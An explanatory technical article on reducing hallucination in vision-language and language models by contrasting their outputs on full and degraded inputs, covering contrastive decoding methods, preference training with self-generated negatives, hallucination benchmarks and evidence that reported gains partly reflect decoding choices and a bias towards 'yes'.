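# Training a Model Against Its Own Answers to Degraded Inputs

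## What a degraded input is and why its answer can serve as a negative

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. Given a photo of a green banana and the question "What colour is the banana?", it will usually answer "green". If asked the same question without the photo, it may well answer "yellow". It had no information about this banana, so the second answer must come from what it learned about bananas in general.

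In one family of methods, researchers run the same model on two inputs. The full input contains the question plus everything the model is supposed to use, such as an image, a source document or an instruction. In the degraded input, researchers have deliberately removed, damaged or replaced part of that material. The model's answer to the degraded input becomes a self-generated negative, an example of what the model should avoid. If the whole image is missing, this answer is called a blind answer.

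Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, described systems trained on data in which most bananas are yellow. Such a system learns more easily to link the words "what", "color" and "bananas" to "yellow" than to find the fruit and check its colour, and it loses little accuracy by doing so. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, showed a newer model a picture of a black banana. As they added more noise to the picture, the probability of "black" fell and the model came to favour "yellow" and "green".

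The blind answer exposes the language prior, which *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) defines as the statistical patterns a model memorised during language pretraining. Models do not always follow this prior. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured photos of everyday objects and asked three models questions such as "What color is this strawberry?" The models named the colour shown in 82 to 84% of cases. But when asked what colour *most* strawberries are, next to a picture of a blue one, they gave the usual colour only 38 to 47% of the time. Relying more on the image therefore does not improve the answer to every question.

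### Scores, probabilities and the gap between two runs

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$, then

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The chosen token joins the text and the model repeats the step.

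Suppose that with the photo the logits are 5 for "green" and 3 for "yellow", and ignore all other tokens. Softmax gives "green" a probability of 0.88. Without the photo the logits are 1 and 4, and the probability of "green" drops to 0.05. The photo therefore adds 4 to the logit for "green" and subtracts 1 from the logit for "yellow". *MAD* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the general intuition that tokens that depend on the image show a large gap in logits between the clean and degraded runs, while tokens that come from the prior have about the same logits in both.

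Grounding is this dependence of an answer on the relevant content of the image or document. Hallucination is content that the supplied material does not support, such as a caption that mentions a fork when the image shows a plate of broccoli and no fork. The gap measures dependence, which is related to but distinct from correctness. A model that misreads the green banana as blue would also show a large gap, in favour of "blue".

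The difference can be used in three places. The first is the output probabilities, where a program adjusts the scores at each step of generation. The second is the activations, the internal numbers the network computes on the way to its scores. Golovanevsky and colleagues subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for its partner, averaged the differences over many pairs, and added the resulting direction to the activations during generation. The third is the weights, which training changes permanently.

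### Ways to degrade an input

The crudest way to degrade an input is to delete the image or source document and keep the question. Adding noise keeps the picture but weakens the evidence in it. Leng and colleagues add a little Gaussian noise repeatedly, and after enough steps the picture is indistinguishable from pure noise. Designers can also mask or crop out part of the image. If the banana is in the missing part, the model has only the rest of the scene and its prior to go on. Swapping in a different image may reveal little about the prior, because the answer may be well grounded in the wrong picture. Finally, designers can leave the material intact and add a bad instruction, such as one that misdirects the model about how to answer.

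Even plain removal of the image covers several conditions. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models questions about images without attaching the images or mentioning that they were missing. On average, the models confidently described visual details over 60% of the time. When the researchers instead told a model that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell markedly. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave an empty response to 79% of questions whose image had been removed. An empty reply, or a remark that no image is attached, makes a poor negative because it differs from the correct answer in an obvious way that has nothing to do with what the image shows.

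### Preference pairs and group rewards

Most of the training methods use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed for human preferences. The data consist of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Older methods first fit a separate reward model to such comparisons and then trained the language model by reinforcement learning to earn high reward without drifting far from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues observed that the best solution to that second problem has a known form, in which the reward of an answer equals

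$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Bigl[\,\log Z(x) + \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Bigr].$$

The term $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. The standard model of preferences (Bradley-Terry) uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself, which for a single pair is

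$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\hat r_w - \hat r_l\right), \qquad \hat r_k = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x)} \quad \text{for } k = w, l.$$

$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns to the whole answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally a copy from before training. Training minimises the average of $\ell_{\text{DPO}}$ over all pairs in the dataset. The logistic function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference. The implicit reward of answer $y_k$ is $\hat r_k$, which is $\beta$ times the log ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference's. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely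 and negative if less likely.

In the banana case, $x$ is the question with the photo, $y_w$ is the "green" that the model produced with the photo, and $y_l$ is the "yellow" that it produced without it. In the simplest arrangement, the loss scores both answers with the photo in place. At the first step the model and the reference are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each update then raises the probability of "green" and lowers that of "yellow", with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks in the wrong order. The formula contains no term for correctness. In the original setting a person judged which answer was better, but with self-generated negatives the order follows from how the designers built the pair, which saves the cost of an annotator.

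A smaller set of methods uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model samples a group of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model or scoring rule assigns each answer a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely, without a second network to predict the expected reward. According to *OR Else* (2026), the quality of this training signal depends on the size of the group and how much the rewards vary within it.

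### Tests for hallucination

Three tests recur in this literature. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR, which measures the share of objects named in captions that are not in the image, and the share of captions with at least one such object. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, a set of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions are about absent objects, chosen at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from objects that often appear with those in the image. AMBER (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,004 annotated images to score both free descriptions and answers to yes/no questions about existence, attributes and relations, without a language model as judge.

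Each score can change for reasons other than better grounding. When Li and colleagues changed the request from "Generate a short caption of the image" to "Provide a brief description of the given image", the share of captions by the model LLaVA that included a hallucinated object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. A model can also lower its CHAIR score by naming fewer objects, which is why AMBER also reports coverage of the real objects. On POPE's random setting, LLaVA answered "yes" to 95% of the questions and was right on 54%, so a general shift toward "no" would have raised its accuracy even without better use of the picture.

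### Earlier forms of the idea

The contrast with a blind model predates today's vision-language models. Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, attached a small question-only network to a visual question answering model. They trained the small network to answer as well as it could, and adjusted the main model's encoding of the question to make the small network fail. Cadene and colleagues used a question-only branch to reweight the training examples, then discarded it after training. In their illustration, the loss for a yellow banana falls from 0.22 to 0.06, and the loss for a green one rises from 0.69 to 1.20. Accuracy rose from 38.5% to 47.1% on a test set whose answers follow a different distribution from the training set. The gain came from yes/no and number questions, while accuracy on the remaining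 category, which includes colour questions, stayed at 43.2%. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) used ensembles to extend the approach to other known dataset biases. In text generation, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, compared a large "expert" model with a small "amateur" and preferred tokens that the expert rated much higher than the amateur did. They noted that the amateur could be the same model with a shortened context, which is a degraded input. They also warned that amateurs "are not always mistaken", since small models get much of grammar and common sense right.

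### Right answers among the negatives

That warning applies to every method in the family. These methods label a self-generated answer as negative because of the input that produced it, whether or not the answer is wrong. If the photo had shown a yellow banana, the answer "yellow", given without seeing the photo, would have been correct, and a method that rejected it anyway would have created a false negative. It is therefore unclear when the contrast teaches a model to use its image or document, and when it teaches some other feature that happens to separate the two sets of answers.

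The accuracy of blind answers varies widely. Asadi and colleagues tested four frontier models on six widely used benchmarks and found that, without the images, the models kept on average 70 to 80% of their accuracy. They also fine-tuned a text-only model of 3 billion parameters on a chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed, and it beat every frontier model and the radiologists on held-out questions. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, found nearly the reverse. Six smaller open models answered 40 to 69% of ordinary benchmark questions correctly with the image and only 5 to 9% without it. The two studies used different models and different questions, so the gap has no single obvious cause. A blind model will get some multiple-choice questions right by luck, and Asadi and colleagues say medical questions are especially open to statistical guessing.

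The figures in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* fall in between. With the image removed, 2,190 of 4,751 questions were answered correctly by at least one of five models. That count overstates what any single model would do, and it mixes knowledge with luck. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) separates knowledge from luck by repeating each task. Of its 522 tasks, a blind model passed 67 at least once in three attempts but only 4 on all three. Asked whether a rower had passed in front of or behind another boat, it correctly answered "behind" once, then gave the opposite answer twice. Repeating the task removes such lucky guesses from a benchmark result, but a training pair that uses "behind" as the negative labels a correct answer as rejected, however the model arrived at it.

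## Subtracting the degraded run while the model generates

The contrast can change a model's answers without any training. At each step of generation, a program runs the model on both the full and the degraded input, subtracts a fraction of the degraded-input logits from the full-input logits, and chooses the next token from the result. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) applied this method to text documents in *Trusting Your Evidence* and called it context-aware decoding. In their opening example, the prompt contained a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but a model with outdated training data still answered "Two" when asked how many the country had won.

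### The formula

Let $x$ be the question, $c$ the document and $y_{<t}$ the answer so far. The full-input run gives a candidate token $y_t$ the probability $p(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t})$, and the run without the document gives it $p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. The ratio of the two shows how much the document changed the token's chances. Its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the document and the token, a measure of how strongly two events go together. Shi and colleagues multiply the ordinary probability by this ratio raised to a power $\alpha$, the contrast strength:

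$$\tilde p(y_t) \propto p(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \left( \frac{p(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \right)^{\alpha}.$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the program then rescales the numbers so that they add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the right-hand side into $(1+\alpha)$ times the log probability with the document minus $\alpha$ times the log probability without it. Within one run, a log probability is the logit minus a constant that is the same for every token, and softmax ignores such constants. Logits can therefore replace the log probabilities:

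$$\tilde z = (1+\alpha)\, z_{\text{full}} - \alpha\, z_{\text{degraded}} = z_{\text{full}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{full}} - z_{\text{degraded}}).$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this is ordinary decoding. If the two runs agree exactly, the bracket is zero and $\alpha$ has no effect on the output.

Image generators already used the same expression. A diffusion model starts from noise and repeatedly predicts which part of it to remove until a picture remains. In classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in 2022, the network makes each prediction twice, with the user's prompt $c$ and without it. The generator then uses $(1+\alpha)\,\epsilon(x,c) - \alpha\,\epsilon(x)$, where $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise and $x$ is the unfinished picture. The difference between the two predictions pushes the picture towards the prompt, just as the difference in logits pushes a text towards its document.

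The name PMI is slightly loose here. As Shin (2026) notes in *BTS*, the denominator of true PMI is an average over all possible images, and the model's output with no image only stands in for that average.

### A green banana and a yellow one

Suppose a model must name the colour of a banana, choosing from only three words, with $\alpha = 1$. Before rescaling, each word's score is its probability with the photo times the ratio.

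| Photo shows | Word | With photo | Without photo | Ratio | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green banana | green | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5.0 | 0.89 |
| | yellow | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| | brown | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| Yellow banana | yellow | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| | green | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6.0 | 0.77 |
| | brown | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.04 |

For the green banana, the scores are 2.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and rescaling them turns a narrow lead for "green" into a large one.

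For the yellow banana, the formula produces an error that ordinary decoding would avoid. The photo might show a green stem or leaves, which would raise the probability of "green" from 0.05 to 0.30, though "yellow" would still be twice as likely. But the formula favours words whose probability rises most from the degraded run to the normal one, and "yellow" has little room to rise because the prior already makes it likely. The prior is correct here, so subtracting it removes useful evidence.

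Tao and Agrawal (2026) give a real case of this kind in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*. A model was asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and it correctly answered "Michael Gambon" without any document. When it was also given a passage naming Gambon, it gave the same answer under ordinary decoding. Under context-aware decoding with the same passage, it answered "Richard Harris", the actor who had died.

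### The plausibility constraint

Ratios also cause a problem with very unlikely tokens. Suppose that in the green banana's case some irrelevant word has a probability of 0.001 with the photo and 0.0000001 without it. Its ratio is 10,000 and its score is 10, four times that of "green", so it would win because of a difference between two tiny probabilities. Leng and colleagues add that subtraction penalises whatever the degraded run gets right, which can promote nonsense.

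Their remedy, which they took from the contrastive decoding of Li, Holtzman and colleagues, is the plausibility constraint. It discards every token whose probability in the full-input run is less than a fraction $\beta$ of the top token's probability:

$$\text{keep } y_t \text{ only if } \; p(y_t \mid \text{full input}) \ge \beta \max_w p(w \mid \text{full input}).$$

Leng and colleagues set $\beta = 0.1$. For the green banana, this gives a cut-off of 0.05, which removes the irrelevant word and keeps all three colours. The constraint does not prevent the error on the yellow banana, because "green" at 0.30 is far above the cut-off of 0.06. Only a $\beta$ above 0.5 would exclude it, and that would also exclude many less likely words that should be chosen.

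Shin derived exactly when the subtraction changes a token. Let $a$ be the favourite of the full-input run and $b$ a rival that survives the constraint. The rival overtakes if and only if

$$\text{PMI}(b) - \text{PMI}(a) > \frac{1}{\alpha} \log \frac{p(a)}{p(b)},$$

with both probabilities on the right taken from the full-input run. For the yellow banana, the left side is 1.79 + 0.35 = 2.14 and the logarithm on the right is 0.69, so "green" wins at any $\alpha$ above about 0.32. The formula also limits what the method can repair. If the full-input run is so confident in a wrong token that no rival survives the constraint, no contrast strength can change the answer.

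### What different methods put in the second run

Shi and colleagues removed the text they wanted the model to follow from the second run's input. This was usually a document, but in one test it was an instruction, such as to write a quote that ends in the word "early", and the second run saw only the opening "Better late than". They tested models from 2021 to 2023. On questions whose documents had been altered to give a different answer, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA followed the altered document 9.6% of the time under ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the subtraction at $\alpha = 1$. On news summaries, with $\alpha = 0.5$, its score on an automatic test of factual consistency rose from 76.8 to 87.8. The exception to these gains was FLAN-T5, which had already trained on the question set. The scores of its two sizes on questions with unaltered documents fell from 81.8% to 80.3% and from 85.5%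 to 82.5%.

*Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (Xu, 2023) repeated the summarisation tests with eight models and added tasks in which the summary must answer a query. The best value of $\alpha$ depended on the task. On one set of news articles, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.3 improved both average factual consistency (85.2 to 88.4) and word overlap with human summaries (29.1 to 30.7). On queries about debates, raising it to 0.5 improved consistency from 32.7 to 38.7 but reduced overlap from 15.5 to 14.5. Xu suspects that the human summaries in the query tasks paraphrase heavily, so a model that follows the source more closely shares fewer words with them.

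Visual contrastive decoding keeps the image in the second run but adds noise to it. Leng and colleagues chose noise because it seemed to amplify two sources of error. With a distorted image, models invented more objects that are frequent in the training data, and more objects that often appear beside those in the picture, such as those usually found with a dining table. At $\alpha = 1$, accuracy on POPE's yes/no questions rose by up to 5.8 percentage points across three models. For LLaVA-1.5 on COCO photographs with randomly chosen absent objects, it rose from 83.3 to 87.7%, mostly because the model recognised more of the objects that were present. On the adversarial questions, which ask about absent objects that often accompany those in the picture, the share of "yes" answers that were correct fell from 83.1 to 79.5%, although overall accuracy rose. Later tests, covered in the next section,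 cast doubt on how much of these gains comes from better use of the image.

M3ID (multi-modal mutual-information decoding), which Favero and colleagues published in 2024, removes the image. By Shin's account, it corrects a token only when the model's confidence on the full input is low, and it strengthens the correction as the text grows longer. Several later decoders also subtract an image-free run. Shin compared noise with removal on 2,400 adversarial POPE questions and found that they did not change the same answers. Removal changed 54 of LLaVA-1.5's answers, and noise changed only 19 of those 54. The changes from noise favoured "yes" by about three to one, while those from removal were more evenly split. Shin used less noise than Leng and colleagues did, so these results may not hold for their exact method. Still, a noised image is itself an input, and the model's output for it need not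 match the model's language prior.

Instruction contrastive decoding leaves the picture intact and adds a misleading role description to the prompt of the second run. Self-introspective decoding, by Huo and colleagues, gives the second run only the visual tokens (the pieces the model divides an image into) that seem least useful. Both methods keep the second run closer to the first than replacing the picture with a blank image or noise would.

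*First Logit Boosting* (Ha, Baek and So, 2026) tested three of these methods on AMBER's image descriptions. The figures below are the percentage of captions that mention at least one object not in the image.

| Method | Second run receives | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | (none) | 48.9 | 51.7 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | noised image | 43.4 | 46.9 |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | misleading instruction | 40.6 | 51.4 |
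| M3ID | no image | 48.4 | 51.4 |

No way of degrading the input was best for both models. The misleading instruction helped LLaVA-1.5 most but had almost no effect on InstructBLIP. M3ID improved LLaVA-1.5's captions in two ways that its figure doesn't reflect. They covered more of the real objects (55.6% against 50.1%), and a smaller share of the objects they named were invented. On a second set of images, however, M3ID raised InstructBLIP's share of faulty captions from 59.0% to 69.8%, and the misleading instruction raised it to 65.7%.

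### Deciding when to subtract

In the yellow banana case, the model already knew the answer. To measure how common such damage is, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, sorted questions by whether the supplied document conflicted with what the model knew. For LLaMA2-13B on the Natural Questions dataset, context-aware decoding raised exact-match accuracy from 38.5 to 40.5% where there was a conflict, but lowered it from 73.1 to 67.5% where there was none. The accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 fell from 52.2 to 35.7% on questions without a conflict. A fixed contrast strength lowered accuracy on questions without a conflict more than it raised accuracy on questions with one, and developers can't know in advance which kind a real application will receive.

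Their own method, COIECD, tests each candidate token for signs of a conflict. It takes the token's surprisal with the document, which is its negative log probability, and compares it with the entropy of the run without the document, which is the average surprisal there. Tokens whose difference lies within a set band count as free of conflict. Writing $p_1$ for the probability without the document and $p_2$ for the probability with it, the score is

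$$\begin{cases} \log p_1 + \alpha\,(\log p_2 - \log p_1) & \text{inside the band}, \\ \log p_2 + \alpha\,(\log p_2 - \log p_1) & \text{outside it}. \end{cases}$$

At $\alpha = 1$, as in the experiments, the upper line reduces to $\log p_2$. The method then leaves tokens inside the band at their ordinary full-input score and applies context-aware decoding to the rest. LLaMA2-13B kept most of its accuracy on questions without a conflict (72.4%) and still gained on those with a conflict (39.9%). The test is imperfect, however, and on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, accuracy without a conflict fell from 96.5% to 90.8%, little better than the 89.3% of context-aware decoding.

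As Tao and Agrawal describe it, AdaCAD sets the contrast strength at each step from the divergence between the two runs, so the correction is weak when the runs nearly agree. For the yellow banana, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is only 0.06, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to a maximum of 0.69 in natural-log units. Setting the contrast strength to 0.06 would keep it well below the 0.32 at which "green" takes over, so the model would answer correctly.

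A weak correction can still tip a close decision, which is why Tao and Agrawal argue for an exact way back. Their decoder, NWCAD, chooses among three sets of logits at every token:

1. If the two runs diverge by no more than a threshold $\tau$ and the run without the document clearly prefers one token, the decoder copies the logits of that run.
2. Otherwise, if the run with the document prefers one token by at least a small margin, the decoder uses those logits unchanged.
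3. Otherwise it falls back on a contrastive method.

When the program always picks the top token, copying the logits at a step guarantees the same choice as without the document. If the rule copies at every step, the whole answer is the same, whether it is right or wrong. With the published settings ($\tau = 0.3$ and a required lead of 0.3), the rule would return "yellow" for both bananas. The green banana's divergence is only 0.11, and "yellow" leads by 0.7 in its blind run. In a sweep on questions selected to isolate each effect, raising $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.5 improved accuracy with distracting passages from 79 to 94% but cut accuracy with helpful passages from 90 to 45%.

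Tao and Agrawal also tested passages on a wider set of questions. Some passages contained a plausible wrong detail, such as a nearby year, without giving the answer. Others supplied an answer the model didn't know. The results for the model Ministral-3-8B, in percent correct, show how each rule affects accuracy.

| Decoding rule | Distracting passage | Helpful passage |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | 36.2 | 5.0 |
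| Ordinary decoding with passage | 34.2 | 45.4 |
| Context-aware decoding | 19.8 | 50.7 |
| AdaCAD | 33.4 | 58.2 |
| NWCAD | 40.0 | 61.4 |

Llama-3.1-70B showed a similar pattern with distracting passages, where context-aware decoding scored 26.6%, AdaCAD 30.4% and NWCAD 46.0%. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are harder to trust because the paper's tables are inconsistent. NWCAD scores 66% on distracting passages in one table and about 30% in two others. One of those two reports a check on 100 questions in which the model scored 50% with no passage, so the safeguard would have failed at its main task.

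NWCAD used its contrastive fallback for only 1 to 2% of tokens, and a version with no fallback did about as well. Most of the benefit came from choosing which run to use at each step. If that holds more widely, comparing the two runs is useful mainly for making that choice, and subtracting one from the other adds little.

Shin tested a different kind of gate, which applies the subtraction only when the image has lowered the probability of the most probable token. On 7,200 POPE questions, LLaVA-1.5 gave the same yes/no answers with this gate as with constant subtraction, but the gate changed the text of 70 to 76% fewer responses. The gate avoids unnecessary edits, but it would not help in the yellow banana example, because the photo lowered the probability of "yellow" and the subtraction would still be applied.

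When a model receives both video and sound, the question determines which input is relevant. MAD, the method of Chung and colleagues, first asks the model whether it needs audio, video or both. The probabilities of those three words become weights $w$, and the contrast strength for each modality is $\gamma w$, with $\gamma = 2.5$. If a hammer is visible and the question is whether anyone can hear it, the weight on audio should be high, so that the sight of the hammer does not lead the model to answer "yes". On CMM, a benchmark for errors that one modality causes in another, accuracy rose from 73.5 to 81.3% for VideoLLaMA2-AV and from 72.7 to 81.4% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Equal weights already brought VideoLLaMA2-AV to 79.4%, so about three quarters of its gain came from contrasting several combinations of inputs and the rest from weighting them by the model's judgement of relevance. On a second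 benchmark, AVHBench, VideoLLaMA2-AV gained less, rising from 77.4 to 79.4%.

### The cost of a second run

All these methods need the logits of both runs, so they cannot be used with commercial models that do not expose them. They also need more computation. Xu counted the tokens a model must process. Ordinary decoding processes the document, the question and the answer once, and context-aware decoding processes the question and the answer a second time. For a document of 1,000 tokens, a question of 20 and a summary of 50, this raises the total by about 7%, from 1,070 to 1,140. Measured time rose far more, from 0.042 to 0.077 seconds per token, because Xu's program made two passes for each token. Both passes can run as one batch, but this takes more memory.

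With images, the added time depends on what the second run contains. Shin measured 85 milliseconds for an ordinary POPE answer, 110 when the second run had no image, and 156 when it had a noised image, which the model has to process like any other picture. MAD needs four runs per token, one for each combination of intact and degraded video and audio. Gates do not reduce the computation, since the program must complete both runs before it can compare them.

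### Fading over long answers

The correction also becomes less effective as an answer gets longer. Ha and colleagues tracked the probabilities that models gave to real and invented objects at each position in a caption. Under visual contrastive decoding, instruction contrastive decoding and M3ID, real objects became less likely later in the caption and invented ones more likely, even though M3ID strengthens its correction as the text grows. They attribute the trend to how these models encode position, which weakens attention to the image as the text moves further from it.

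The design of the contrast probably adds to the problem. Both runs continue the same text, so the blind run soon has a detailed description to work from. After "a plate with a knife and", it will predict "fork" about as readily as the run that has the image. The two sets of logits then nearly cancel, and the subtraction has little to amplify. Shin's measurements on 50 captions are consistent with this. They use a score that is high when the two runs agree and the blind run already gives the chosen word a high probability. The average score rose from 0.34 in the first 25 tokens to 0.52 after the fiftieth token.

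Ha and colleagues responded by dropping the second run. Their method stores the logits for the first token, which the model computes right after processing the image. It then adds them to the logits at every later step, with a weight that grows from 0 towards 0.3. A plausibility constraint keeps out words that do not fit. On AMBER, the method lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object from 48.9% to 31.6%, without reducing coverage of real objects and with almost no extra time.

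Much of that improvement seems to come from phrasing. The stored logits favour "The", the most common first word of a caption, and a sentence that begins with "The" tends to refer back to something already mentioned. When Ha and colleagues kept only the logit for "The", the share of invented objects among those named fell from 11.9% to 6.5%. Keeping only the logits for nouns, which should carry the visual evidence, lowered it to 9.2%, and the full method lowered it to 5.7%.

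## Whether the subtraction removes unsupported content

The subtraction reduces hallucination only if it lowers the scores of words the image does not support relative to those of words it does. Let $\Delta_w = z_{\text{full}}(w) - z_{\text{degraded}}(w)$ be the gap between the two runs' logits for word $w$. The subtraction adds $\alpha\Delta_w$ to the ordinary score of $w$, so the score of a supported word $A$ rises relative to that of an unsupported word $B$ only if $\Delta_A > \Delta_B$. Benchmark scores can rise for reasons unrelated to this condition.

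### Greedy decoding and a lean towards "yes"

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, traced the gains on POPE's yes/no questions to two such reasons. One is how the program picks each token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, while greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Asked about a cell phone that was not in the picture, LLaVA-1.5 gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Greedy decoding always answers this question correctly, while sampling gets it wrong about one time in eleven. But the plausibility constraint, at its usual setting of 0.1, discards every token below 9.12%. That removes "yes", so sampling is correct every time even without the subtraction.

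On questions about COCO photographs, with absent objects chosen at random, LLaVA-1.5 scored 83.6% with sampling and 87.1% with greedy decoding. Leng and colleagues had measured their rise from 83.3 to 87.7% against a sampled baseline, so greedy decoding alone would have produced most of it. Yin and colleagues also sampled with the constraint but without the contrast. On adversarial questions about a second image collection, GQA, the constraint alone raised accuracy from 75.1 to 76.3%, and the full method reached 76.4%. On the COCO questions, the constraint alone reached 85.4% and the full method 87.8%, so the constraint accounts for less than half of the gain there.

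A shift towards "yes" explains much of the remainder. The right answer to half of POPE's questions is "yes", but on the COCO set LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" only 39.2% of the time under greedy decoding. Contrast with a noised image raised that share to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On the adversarial GQA questions, the model already answered "yes" too often. The contrast raised the share from 54.0% to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

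The subtraction pushes the model towards "yes" because noise hides objects. The model answered "yes" only 28.2% of the time when given noised COCO photographs, so subtracting that run favours "yes". In another example, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly counted four uncut fruits. Its count fell to three, two and then zero as the researchers added noise, but it still answered four with the subtraction. The noise had removed visual evidence, and the degraded run no longer contained the original mistake for the subtraction to remove.

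Yin and colleagues then built two methods that could not improve grounding. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other switched the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. On the random COCO questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored 90.2% and 90.0% with these methods, compared with 89.2% with the noised-image contrast and 86.7% with plain greedy decoding.

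The contrast had no such advantage on tasks without a yes/no answer. Under greedy decoding, it raised the share of captions with an invented object by 3.8 percentage points and lowered caption quality on the NoCaps benchmark from 83.8 to 81.2. *ClearSight* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) also reports a 5% loss on science questions. It gives the loss on NoCaps as 19% in one place and 45% in another, so the size of that loss is uncertain.

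Removing the image does somewhat better than adding noise to it. With greedy decoding throughout, Shin found that removal raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on adversarial POPE questions from 83.6 to 84.5%, while noise lowered it to 80.7%. Across three models and three question sets, removal was never worse than greedy decoding alone, and it was significantly better in four of the nine comparisons. In captions for 500 COCO images, neither form of contrast reduced hallucination, and removal made one of the two CHAIR measures significantly worse.

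### Whether the shift follows the hallucinations

A general push towards "yes" could still contain useful information if it were weaker where the object is absent. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested this inside LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the activations at an earlier layer, as if generation stopped there. At each layer $\ell$ they computed the lead of "yes" over "no", and then the difference in that lead between the two runs:

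$$m_\ell = z_\ell^{\text{yes}} - z_\ell^{\text{no}}, \qquad \Delta_\ell = m_\ell^{\text{full}} - m_\ell^{\text{degraded}}.$$

A positive $\Delta_\ell$ means that the contrast pushes the answer towards "yes". Out of 9,000 POPE questions, the model said "yes" to 257 about absent objects and to 3,453 about present ones. The researchers measured how well $\Delta_\ell$ separates these two groups with the AUC. Here this is the probability that the contrast pushes a random hallucinated "yes" further towards "no" than a random correct one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The results at the output layer were:

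| Degraded run | AUC | Mean shift, hallucinated "yes" | Mean shift, correct "yes" | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noised image | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 85.0% |
| Misleading instruction | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 85.0% |
| Least useful visual tokens (self-introspective decoding) | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 85.9% |

Plain greedy decoding scored 85.5%. The noised-image contrast was barely distinguishable from chance, and it pushed 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further towards "yes". Self-introspective decoding also pushed both groups towards "yes", though it pushed the hallucinated answers less. The misleading instruction moved hallucinated answers towards "no", but its effect on the two groups differed by only 0.11, compared with a typical lead of 3.16 for "yes" over "no".

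The information needed for a better correction was available early. Simple classifiers trained on the activations could detect whether the object was present by layer 8 of 32 and could predict whether the model would hallucinate by layer 12. For noised images, the mean shift on hallucinated answers stayed near zero over those layers, peaked at +17.88 at layer 19, and shrank to +3.32 by the output. The contrast misses this information largely because the degraded run has it too, and whatever the two runs share cancels in the subtraction. The degraded runs' activations still separated present from absent objects with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.94.

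A weak test could produce the same null result, so Bendre and colleagues built an artificial shift that suppressed "yes" when a classifier judged the object absent. This shift reached an AUC of 0.88. The test could also detect a selective signal 9 to 24 times smaller than the shifts the three methods produced.

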